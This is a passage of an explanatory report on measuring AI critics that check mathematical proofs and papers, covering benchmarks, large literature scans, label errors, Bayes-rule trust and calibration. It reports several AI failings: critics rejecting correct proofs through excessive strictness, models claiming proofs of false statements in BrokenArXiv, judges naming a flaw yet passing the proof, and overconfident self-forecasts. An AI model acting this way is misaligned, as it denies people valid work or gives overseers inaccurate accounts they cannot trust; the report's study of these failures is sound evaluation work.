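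The recall figures also have weaknesses. An OpenAI language model judges whether a report matches a known issue, and two of the eleven models tested, including the leader, also come from OpenAI. The benchmark's developers have not measured whether this favours OpenAI's models. The corrected versions of the preprints are public, and some of the preprints date from 2024, so the repaired proofs may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. An author who corrected a preprint in 2026 may also have learned of the error by asking a model to check it, which would tilt the list of known issues towards errors that models can find.

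### New errors, confirmed one at a time

The best-documented discovery by an AI critic concerns a cryptography preprint in which Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have built a SNARG, a short certificate that lets anyone quickly confirm that a long computation is correct. Cryptographers could already build SNARGs, but only in idealised models or from assumptions that are less standard or require very complex machinery. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only "learning with errors", a widely trusted assumption that researchers believe holds even against quantum computers.

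*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of Google's internal models found the flaw in a preprint. The preprint's construction uses random choices to compress a long proof into a short digest. The preprint's definition requires two valid proofs that look the same in the part someone inspects to produce the same digest for every random choice, but the construction achieves this only for nearly every random choice.

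The difference matters because an attacker could search for one of the exceptions and use it to forge a certificate for a false statement, even though an honest user choosing at random would almost never meet one. The security proof assumed that there were no exceptions, so it failed, and the main theorem was left without a proof.

The Google researchers told the model to write a review, criticise that review for mistakes, revise it, and criticise it again before giving a final version. In their experience, simply asking the model to check a paper often produces superficial reviews or invented errors. They then sent the final review to two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who read the paper independently and confirmed the flaw. Guan and Yogev agreed, and added a note to their preprint saying that the proof of the main theorem had a gap.

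*When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes the same episode from the perspective of cryptographers, who had celebrated the result when it appeared. A few days later, Guan announced that the paper had a bug which she and Yogev did not know how to fix, and they eventually published a revised version without the main claim. Their acceptance of the flag is very strong confirmation that it was correct, since they had the most to lose from it.

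This is still one flag on one paper. Woodruff and colleagues mention that the model also produced "some noise", meaning less relevant issues. Mohnblatt points out that they do not make clear whether any of this noise was wrong, and asks how often the method raises false alarms on a large sample of papers. A collection of successful case studies cannot show that rate, because its editors would have had no reason to include a paper on which the critic found nothing or flagged a correct step.

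In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in areas he follows. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked all five flags and found that they were real, and some were counterexamples to the stated theorems. This does not establish that the AI's flags are almost always right, since a critic whose flags are right only 60% of the time would get five out of five in about 8% of such trials. He also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

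One of Castillo-Ramirez's examples shows how hard it is to establish that an error is new. He asked ChatGPT to check a paper he had co-written in 2023 because he had long had doubts about a calculation in its last section. ChatGPT found that the proof of Theorem 17 wrongly describes certain sets, though in its assessment the theorem would survive the correction. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, which no reader of the published paper could have known. Castillo-Ramirez notes that many mistakes are known to specialists but never written down, so people may already have caught an error that appears in no correction or database.

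Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes a case without such doubt in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In July 2026 he wanted an exposition of some theory in algebraic geometry that he needs for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave several classic papers to two AI models and had them write the exposition together. After reading it, he sent it to the developers of another AI tool, Logos. The next day they told him that one of the exposition's claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample.

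Buzzard looked and agreed, though he had missed the error himself. He was struck that the tool had proved the claim wrong, rather than merely reporting difficulty in following the argument. His account is evidence that a critic can catch something an expert reader missed. It is not evidence about the mathematical literature, because the faulty text was written by AI and was not a published paper.

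Castillo-Ramirez thinks he can verify a simple counterexample in a few minutes. The flagged error in cryptography took more work to check because the outside experts had to establish that the security proof depended on the faulty property.

### What large scans confirm

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a critic based on GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from three leading AI publication venues. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and miscalculations. A second copy rechecked each reported mistake and discarded those it judged to be false alarms.

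The critic reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of the total. Most were small, but the critic marked some as potentially substantive, meaning they might change a result or mislead a reader.

In one example, the critic found a false assumption in a paper that had already passed peer review. The paper presents a theorem about neural networks that process graphs, which states that different graphs always receive different representations. The proof assumes that if two graphs have the same representation, then corresponding nodes have the same values. But the last step of the network pools the values without recording which node each one came from. Two graphs can therefore have the same representation even if corresponding nodes have different values, just as two classes can have identical lists of exam marks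 but different pupils.

Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags on 60 of the papers and judged 263 to be real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. This is far higher than any precision in SPOT. It also undermines SPOT's assumption that an unlisted error is very unlikely. If ordinary published papers contain several small mistakes each, some of the flags that SPOT counted as false were probably right.

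The 83.2% needs careful interpretation because Bianchi and colleagues did the checking themselves, without asking the papers' authors. They had built the critic and knew that each passage they judged came from it. They also drew the 60 papers only from those in which the critic had reported a potentially substantive mistake, which made up between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Precision could be lower in the other papers, where the critic found only minor points, or higher if minor points are easier to get right.

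The 316 flags are also under 3% of the roughly 11,600 that the critic raised. Bianchi and colleagues use the full set to argue that published AI papers are getting worse, since flags per paper at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers do not explain the whole rise, because it persists when the critic reads only the first ten pages. But flag counts track mistake counts only if the critic's precision and recall stay the same from year to year, and Bianchi and colleagues report only one overall figure for precision. They estimated recall at 60% using mistakes they planted in five of their own papers.

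*From Euler to Today* (2025), by Igor Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, describes an automated system he built to referee tens of thousands of mathematics papers. This scan was much larger, but its findings are much less well confirmed. The system reported errors in 11.4% of the papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of those on numerical analysis and 3.6% of those on geometric topology. It also reported problems in seven works by Leonhard Euler.

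Rivin describes no systematic check of these reports by anyone else, though he says the system found errors in his own papers, which he was well placed to judge. His figures also conflict. The number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract, over 65,000 in the conclusion, and 48,996 when the fields in his main table are added up. The table gives category theory an error rate of 6.1%, but elsewhere he puts it at 0%.

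The system compares each paper's argument with a proof of its own, and its verdict is often "both wrong", as in four of the seven Euler cases. One of these concerns which infinite sums of powers of x have a finite expression. The system offers the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and correctly gives the sum as (1 + x)/(1 − x³). But its explanation describes these exponents as having "unbounded gaps", when neighbouring exponents are never more than 2 apart. The example may still refute what Euler wrote, depending on exactly what he claimed, but the explanation is wrong either way. Rivin printed it as one of his selected cases.

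A rate such as 9.6% is the share of papers that one system flagged. To estimate the share that contain errors, someone would have to check random samples of both the flagged and unflagged papers.

Google DeepMind's audit of December 2026 used AI to translate the definitions, theorems and proofs of research papers into Lean code, which Lean's kernel then checked. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, puts the collection at about 28,000 papers and almost 240,000 Lean files. The record lists 1,109 of the papers, about 4%, as having a key result that the AI disproved.

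These disproofs show an error in a paper only if the code states the paper's claim accurately, since Lean would also accept a disproof of the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. On the project's website, *Formal Papers*, Google DeepMind describes the match between the papers and the encoded statements as experimental and in need of human verification. According to 新智元, the project's documentation also includes a warning that a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong. The records label the papers as reviewed by AI agents and their authors as not yet contacted.

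The 1,109 disproofs are therefore unconfirmed flags. They are unusually convenient to check, though, because a specialist only has to compare the encoded statement with the one in the paper, not verify the disproof. If the statements matched in even a tenth of the cases, the audit would have found more than a hundred papers with a false key result.

### A fall in the rate of major errors

In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a study of this kind of error detection. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, who co-wrote the study, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. They sorted the results into three grades: "edge" cases, which break the literal wording of a theorem whose intention is clear; minor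 errors, which are simple to repair; and major errors, which mean that a central claim needs reworking.

| | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |
| Edge | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| Minor | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

The percentages come from the study, and the counts in brackets are the whole numbers that give those percentages. In almost two-thirds of the earlier papers, the model found a counterexample to a main theorem as written, but it usually affected only a detail of the wording or something the author could easily fix. Counting every counterexample as a mathematical failure would give a failure rate about ten times as high as counting only the major ones.

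Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified", but doesn't say whether a person, another model or a computer calculation verified it. This matters most for the major errors. A calculation can confirm that an object violates a formula, but someone still has to judge whether the model extracted the theorem correctly and whether the author had stated a missing condition elsewhere in the paper. A paper with a true theorem and a proof that can't be repaired would be counted in the top row of the table.

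The observed rate of major errors fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, but the later figure comes from only two of 137 papers. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. Given sampling error, the true rate was probably between 4% and 8% in the earlier period and between 0.2% and 5% in the later one. If the true rate had not changed, two or fewer of the 41 major errors would be in the later group less than 2% of the time. So the true rate very likely fell, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is much too large a change to be sampling error, though the mix of subjects could also have changed.

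Gehrunger offers two explanations. He thinks it likely that some authors already check their drafts with AI and correct the errors it finds before posting. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The other explanation is that AI wrote parts of the more recent papers, and models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-written arguments. Over a quarter of the papers posted on the same preprint server in August and September acknowledged some use of AI.

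The difference matters to an overseer because the first explanation means that newer papers are more reliable, while the second means that the critic has become worse at finding errors and newer papers may contain as many as before, or more. Specialists could find out which is right by reading a sample of the later papers themselves. Researchers could also compare papers with and without disclosed AI use, but they would need a far larger sample, because at a rate of 1.46% even a thousand papers would yield only about 15 major errors.

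Even if authors' own checks explain the whole fall, papers have improved less than the figures suggest. Suppose 10% of papers contain a major error and a critic can find 60% of these errors. A study using this critic will report major errors in 6% of papers. If three-quarters of authors then run the same critic before posting and fix everything it finds, the reported figure drops by three-quarters, to 1.5%. But the errors the critic cannot find remain in 4% of papers, so the true share of papers with a major error drops only from 10% to 5.5%. The critic's recall on newly posted papers also falls from 60% to about 27%, although the critic has not changed.

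## How well AI critics judge proofs whose errors are already known

Researchers can measure a critic's false alarm rate with a labelled set of proofs, but not with tests like MathErrataBench that use real papers. To build such a set, they collect proofs, usually written by AI models, and experts read each one in full and record whether it is correct. In some sets, the experts also mark the step where the proof goes wrong and explain the error.

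When a proof's error is already known, researchers can separately score a critic's verdict on the whole proof, the step it marks as wrong and the reason it gives. Critics score highest on the verdict.

### The verdict

Let A be the share of correct proofs that the critic accepts, which is 100% minus its false alarm rate. Let R be the share of flawed proofs that it rejects, for whatever reason. Most studies combine these rates in one of two ways:

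balanced accuracy = (A + R) / 2

balanced F1 = 2AR / (A + R)

A critic that accepts every proof has A = 100% and R = 0%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, and its balanced F1 is 0. Balanced F1 also penalises milder imbalances. A critic with both rates at 70% scores 70% on both measures, while one with A = 95% and R = 45% has the same balanced accuracy but a balanced F1 of 61%.

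*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three collections that human experts had already graded. In the two collections graded out of 7, only proofs that scored 7 counted as correct. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only about one point.

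The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues had each model judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. On this measure, even the most consistent small model scored about 7.6 points below the least consistent leading model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model began rejecting correct proofs. An overseer who changes a critic's prompt therefore cannot rely on accuracy figures measured with the old one.

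*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses university mathematics instead of olympiad problems. Five models wrote over 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Seven models then judged the proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass, so a proof could pass with small gaps in its exposition.

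The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate of the AI judges, at 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors largely cancel out in its pass rate. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 74%. Gonzalez and colleagues considered GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge, and it still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

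The judges' errors also varied by branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because the models penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts accepted. An overseer therefore can't assume that a judge's record in one branch applies to another, let alone outside mathematics.

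Gonzalez and colleagues tried to change GPT-5.2 Pro's grading standard by telling it to penalise proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. Together with the strict prompt's large effect on GPT-5.2, this suggests that making a critic harsher in general is easier than making it apply a particular standard.

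### The first wrong step

To score location, researchers replace R in the formulas above with L:

L = flawed proofs where the critic names the labelled first wrong step / all flawed proofs

L cannot exceed R, since a critic has to reject a proof in order to name a wrong step in it.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) provides an early baseline. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers then tested 29 critics, including the three models that had written the solutions.

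The published scores are two averages, balanced accuracy and balanced F1, which together determine the underlying rates. The table shows the rates calculated from them for four critics, in runs where the critic labelled every step.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted (A) | Flawed solutions rejected (R) | First wrong step named (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
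| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but located the first error correctly in 68%, a gap of 26 points. Some of these misses may be harmless, because two careful readers can disagree about which of two neighbouring steps contains the fault. And 68% is far better than guessing, since the solutions averaged nine steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is 40 points, which is harder to explain by such disagreements.

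Part of the difficulty comes from how experimenters prompt the critic. When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly for the first wrong step, its balanced accuracy in locating the error was 52.5%. When they had it label every step and took the first one it marked as wrong, its accuracy rose to 66.1%. The weakest critics gained little from such changes in prompting because they marked almost every step as correct.

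The verdicts in this table are better than those of some newer critics in later tests, and the difference comes from who wrote the proofs. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, and all three of the models that wrote the solutions caught its mistakes most easily. As models get better at writing proofs, their remaining errors are harder to see, so a critic's score can fall from one year's test to the next even if the critic has improved.

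### The reason

The first error in a proof may be trivial. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked experts to distinguish fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. Their VerifierBench contains 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They favoured proofs that had received conflicting verdicts when another model judged them repeatedly, so the set is harder than a random sample.

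One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The later steps show that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve even though the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The theorem is true, but the same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number. Any n greater than 1 is smaller than n², so only 1 could be the largest.

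A critic that rejects this proof only because of the signs in step 5 reaches the right verdict and names the first step that contains a slip. But an author who followed its report would correct the signs and still have an invalid proof.

Kong and colleagues count an objection as matching the experts' only if it concerns the same step, gives materially the same reason and is supported by the text of the proof. On a flawed proof, a critic earns a credit of 1 for finding the fatal error and any recoverable ones before it, without significant false objections. It earns 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses or adds something minor, 0.5 if it rejects the proof mainly for other reasons, and 0 if it accepts the proof. The score for reasons replaces R with the average credit:

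C = sum of credits on flawed proofs / number of flawed proofs

An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns the credits by comparing each report with the experts' notes. Its assignments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven critics tested.

| Critic | Correct proofs accepted (A) | Flawed proofs rejected (R) | Average credit for reasons (C) | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with reasons |
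|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy on these verdicts is 71.5%, compared with 87.7% in the olympiad study. The two studies used different proofs, prompts and reasoning settings, so neither figure is a general measure of the model's accuracy.

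Across all eleven critics, the score on flawed proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points once grading took the critics' reasons into account. This understates the problem, because a critic that rejects a flawed proof for an irrelevant reason still earns half the credit. GPT-5.5's figures imply an average credit of about 0.75 for each flawed proof it rejected. That average could mean that it always found the fatal error and made only minor mistakes, or that half its reports were exact and the other half missed the fatal error.

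GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 correct proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as objections to conventional omissions or harmless notation. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, it accepted only 53% of the correct proofs, although it was the best of the eleven models at writing proofs for the same problems. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to be better at catching flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78), but proving skill correlated only weakly with the overall score (0.21). An overseer who picks the model that is best at writing proofs as a critic may therefore get many false alarms.

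Even if the overseer only wants verdicts, it matters whether a critic reaches correct ones for the wrong reasons, because she uses its past record to predict how it will do on the next proof. Suppose a labelled set has 100 correct and 100 flawed proofs. One critic finds the actual error in 80 of the flawed proofs and wrongly objects to 10 of the correct ones. Another objects whenever a proof contains the word "clearly", which appears in 80 of the flawed proofs and 10 of the correct ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 85%. If a new model that never uses the word starts writing the proofs, the second critic will accept everything and its balanced accuracy will drop to 50%, while the first may do as well as before. The overseer could not have predicted this difference from their verdicts on the labelled set.

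Scoring the location might not have alerted her either. Authors often write "clearly" just where an argument is weak, so the second critic could have pointed to the right step fairly often, and only the reasons it gave would have revealed the problem. Real critics can also rely on surface features, though less heavily. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak, at about 0.16.

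Naik and colleagues describe two common ways critics come to accept flawed proofs. The critic may repeat the faulty reasoning and endorse it, or silently supply the missing argument and then judge the repaired proof. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and reject the original if it needed specific changes. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified 137 of 140 errors, counting an error as found if any prompt found it. The strictest single prompt found 108. These numbers are less reliable than those based on experts' annotations because another model, GPT-5 Mini, labelled the errors and the researchers inspected only 15 of its labels.

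A critic that rejects a proof whenever any of 12 prompts produces an objection would raise far too many false alarms. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 readings, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the readings were favorable. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. Repetition alone may achieve little. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B and saw almost no improvement. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on individual steps from about 60% to 71%.

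### False statements presented as true

Critics are told to look for faults, but BrokenArXiv, a test from the MathArena project, measures how models respond when the request implies that a false statement is true. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how they took statements from the abstracts of recent papers and made them false, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. They then asked models to prove the altered statements. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof.

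The May 2026 version has 87 statements. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of them and GPT-5.4 on 37.7%. The other models in the main comparison did much worse: Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 14.2%, Kimi K2.6 on 13.7%, Step 3.5 Flash on 9.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since then.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 49% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench when asked to check them, but resisted only 16% of false statements when asked to prove them. The two tests used different material, so the comparison is loose. Still, it gives an overseer a reason to ask whether a theorem is true before asking for help proving it.

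BrokenArXiv contains only false statements, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. *Euston* (2026), which describes a method for training models not to go along with false mathematics, uses a test with both true and false statements. The test takes one of each from 200 source papers, so a model that refused every request would score 50%. With only false statements, the training might appear to succeed even if it just made the model reject everything.

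BrokenArXiv's labels can also be wrong, because an altered statement is certain to be false only if the original paper is right, and many recent preprints contain theorems that are false as written. If a paper's claim is wrong, the altered statement could be true, and a model that proved it would be marked as having failed.

### When the labels are wrong

Experts make mistakes too, and these matter more as critics improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The specialists who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

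The physics test measured problem solving, but the same thing can happen to a critic. Suppose experts label 100 proofs as correct and 100 as flawed, but 10 of the "correct" ones contain an error that the experts missed. A perfect critic rejects all 110 flawed proofs. The test counts 10 of those rejections as false alarms, which gives the critic a false alarm rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 95%. A second critic that misses only the 10 errors the experts missed gets a balanced accuracy of 100%. The test therefore ranks the worse critic higher, and the second critic's score would fall if it learned to find those 10 errors.

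If label errors are independent of the critic's errors, the damage is milder. Let p be the probability that the critic's verdict is right and e the probability that the label is wrong. The critic agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong (e = 10%), a perfect critic scores 90% and a critic that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The better critic still comes first, but both scores are too low and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4. These figures assume that the critics' mistakes are independent of the labeling mistakes, which is unlikely because an error subtle enough to escape an expert will probably escape many critics too.

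This casts some doubt on whether all 95 of GPT-5.5's false alarms were false. Kong and colleagues sort them into excessive strictness, misinterpretation and "other", with no category for errors that the experts missed. They are probably right that most of the objections were petty. But if even ten were sound, the model's false alarm rate on correct proofs would be lower than reported.

AI can also influence the labels directly. Kong and colleagues showed their annotators AI models' assessments but told them not to trust these by default. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Dekoninck and colleagues had a panel of AI models grade the solutions before people reviewed them. After the review, Claude Opus 4.6's solutions scored 47.0%, exactly what GPT-5.4 had given them, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66.1%. GPT-5.4 may be an excellent grader, but reviewers who start from a plausible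 grade may also miss what the AI missed, which would inflate the agreement.

Having several experts read each proof only partly helps. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem whenever possible and had a third settle disagreements, which catches an error that one reader misses but not one that both miss. Chandra and colleagues found their errors by rechecking cases where a strong model disagreed with the answer key. This is efficient, but it misses cases where the model and the key share the same wrong answer. A fairer check would also include a random sample of cases where the model and the key agreed, and would not tell the experts which objections came from the critic.

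## Turning a critic's record into a probability

Testing a critic on labelled proofs measures how often it catches flawed work and how often it objects to correct work. An overseer using the critic needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, and how likely work is to contain an error when the critic finds none. Both probabilities also depend on the base rate, which is the share of all the work that contains errors, so a critic that is trustworthy in one setting may be much less so in another.

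### After a flag and after a clean report

Suppose a critic either flags a paper as seriously flawed or passes it. Its recall is 77%, its false alarm rate is 10%, and 6% of papers contain a serious error. Of 1,000 papers, 60 contain a serious error, and the critic flags about 46 of them. It also flags 94 of the other 940. Only 46 of its 140 flags (33%) are right. Of the 860 papers it passes, 14 (1.6%) contain a serious error.

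Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f:

P(error, given a flag) = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

P(error, given no flag) = (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + (1 − f)(1 − b))

| Base rate | Chance of an error after a flag | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 6% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 89% | 20% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 77% is GPT-6 Astra's recall in MathErrataBench, measured over individual issues rather than whole papers. That benchmark does not measure false alarms, so the 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption. It is plausible for a careful critic, since the five VerifierBench critics described earlier wrongly rejected between 4% and 22% of correct proofs. But GPT-6 Astra reports about fifteen issues per paper, so it would probably flag almost every correct paper if every reported issue counted as a flag.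 The base rates of 6% and 1.5% are close to the two rates of major errors in the MathArena study, which counted only errors that a counterexample could expose. A base rate of 50% might describe first drafts or proofs by a weak model.

The rule is easier to use with odds. At any base rate, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by r/f, which is 7.7 here, and a clean report multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), or about 0.26. When errors are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than recall for deciding whether to believe a flag. At a 6% base rate, raising recall to 100% would increase the chance that a flag is right from 33% to only 39%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 83%. Prompts can easily raise the false alarm rate. The error-hunting prompts that Naik and colleagues developed wrongly faulted up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, with the same recall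 and base rate, only 12% of flags would be right.

Clean reports become unreliable when correct work is rare. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 AI-written proofs for two hard olympiad problems, all of which had critical errors. It rejected 41 and passed seven, so it was right 85% of the time, but every proof it passed was wrong. A majority vote over five judgements did not fix this.

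### Confidence in individual flags

These calculations give every flag from a critic the same probability. A critic could give the overseer more information by attaching a confidence to each flag, if those confidences are calibrated. Confidences are calibrated when they match how often the flags are right, so flags given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Five invented flags show how to score this. The outcome y is 1 for a real error and 0 for a false alarm.

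| Flag | Stated confidence p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of the last column, here 1.38/5 = 0.276. A perfect score is 0, and a critic that gave every flag a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, so this critic did slightly worse. More than half of the 1.38 total comes from flag 2, where the critic was confident but wrong.

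A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of flags that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. This critic's points are at (90%, 50%), (60%, 50%) and (20%, 0%), all below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of flags at each point, which here is (2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.24.

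Good calibration alone does not make confidences useful. If half of a critic's flags are right, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving every flag 50%, but this does not help an overseer choose which flags to check. A more useful critic might give half its flags 90% and the rest 10%, and be right at exactly those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.25. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models to state their confidence in their own proofs for 398 challenges in theoretical computer science. It reports both calibration error and the share of proofs accepted. Readers need both figures because a model that rarely succeeds can get a low calibration error by always stating low confidence.

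There is little published data on flags in research papers, but there is some on related tasks. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-8B, rated answers to mathematics problems out of 10. It gave most of them a 10, and about half the answers were correct at every rating. After training, the ratings varied more and tracked the share of correct answers much more closely.

A model's forecasts of its own success can be far too high even when it picks the problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. Thirteen dropped out because they turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast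 for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%.

| Forecast | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts' Brier score was 0.351, again worse than forecasting 50% every time. Selecting problems with high forecasts probably made the overconfidence look worse, because many of those forecasts will be too high. Still, a randomly chosen problem that the model settled had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, so someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest forecasts.

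Forecasts can rank cases well without being calibrated, since dividing every forecast by ten would change the probabilities but not the ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests a method for scoring AI reasoning, therefore reports no calibration figures. Its scores can rank cases, but anyone who needs probabilities would have to add and validate a separate calibration stage.

A critic judging a finished proof may be better calibrated than a model predicting its own success, though overconfidence also appears in tasks closer to checking. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had models fill gaps in short formal proofs and found overconfidence so widespread that accepting only high-confidence answers would be unreliable. A critic's verdict can also conflict with its own explanation. When Gonzalez and colleagues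 let their judges write critiques, the judges often identified a substantial flaw and then passed the proof anyway, so an overseer who read only the verdict would miss the flaw.

If a critic is systematically overconfident, an overseer can correct its stated confidence using cases with known outcomes. One method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success rate. Another, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that both methods greatly reduced calibration error on the kind of mathematics questions used to fit them, but that the corrections often carried over unevenly to other question sets and models.

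### How little a small record proves

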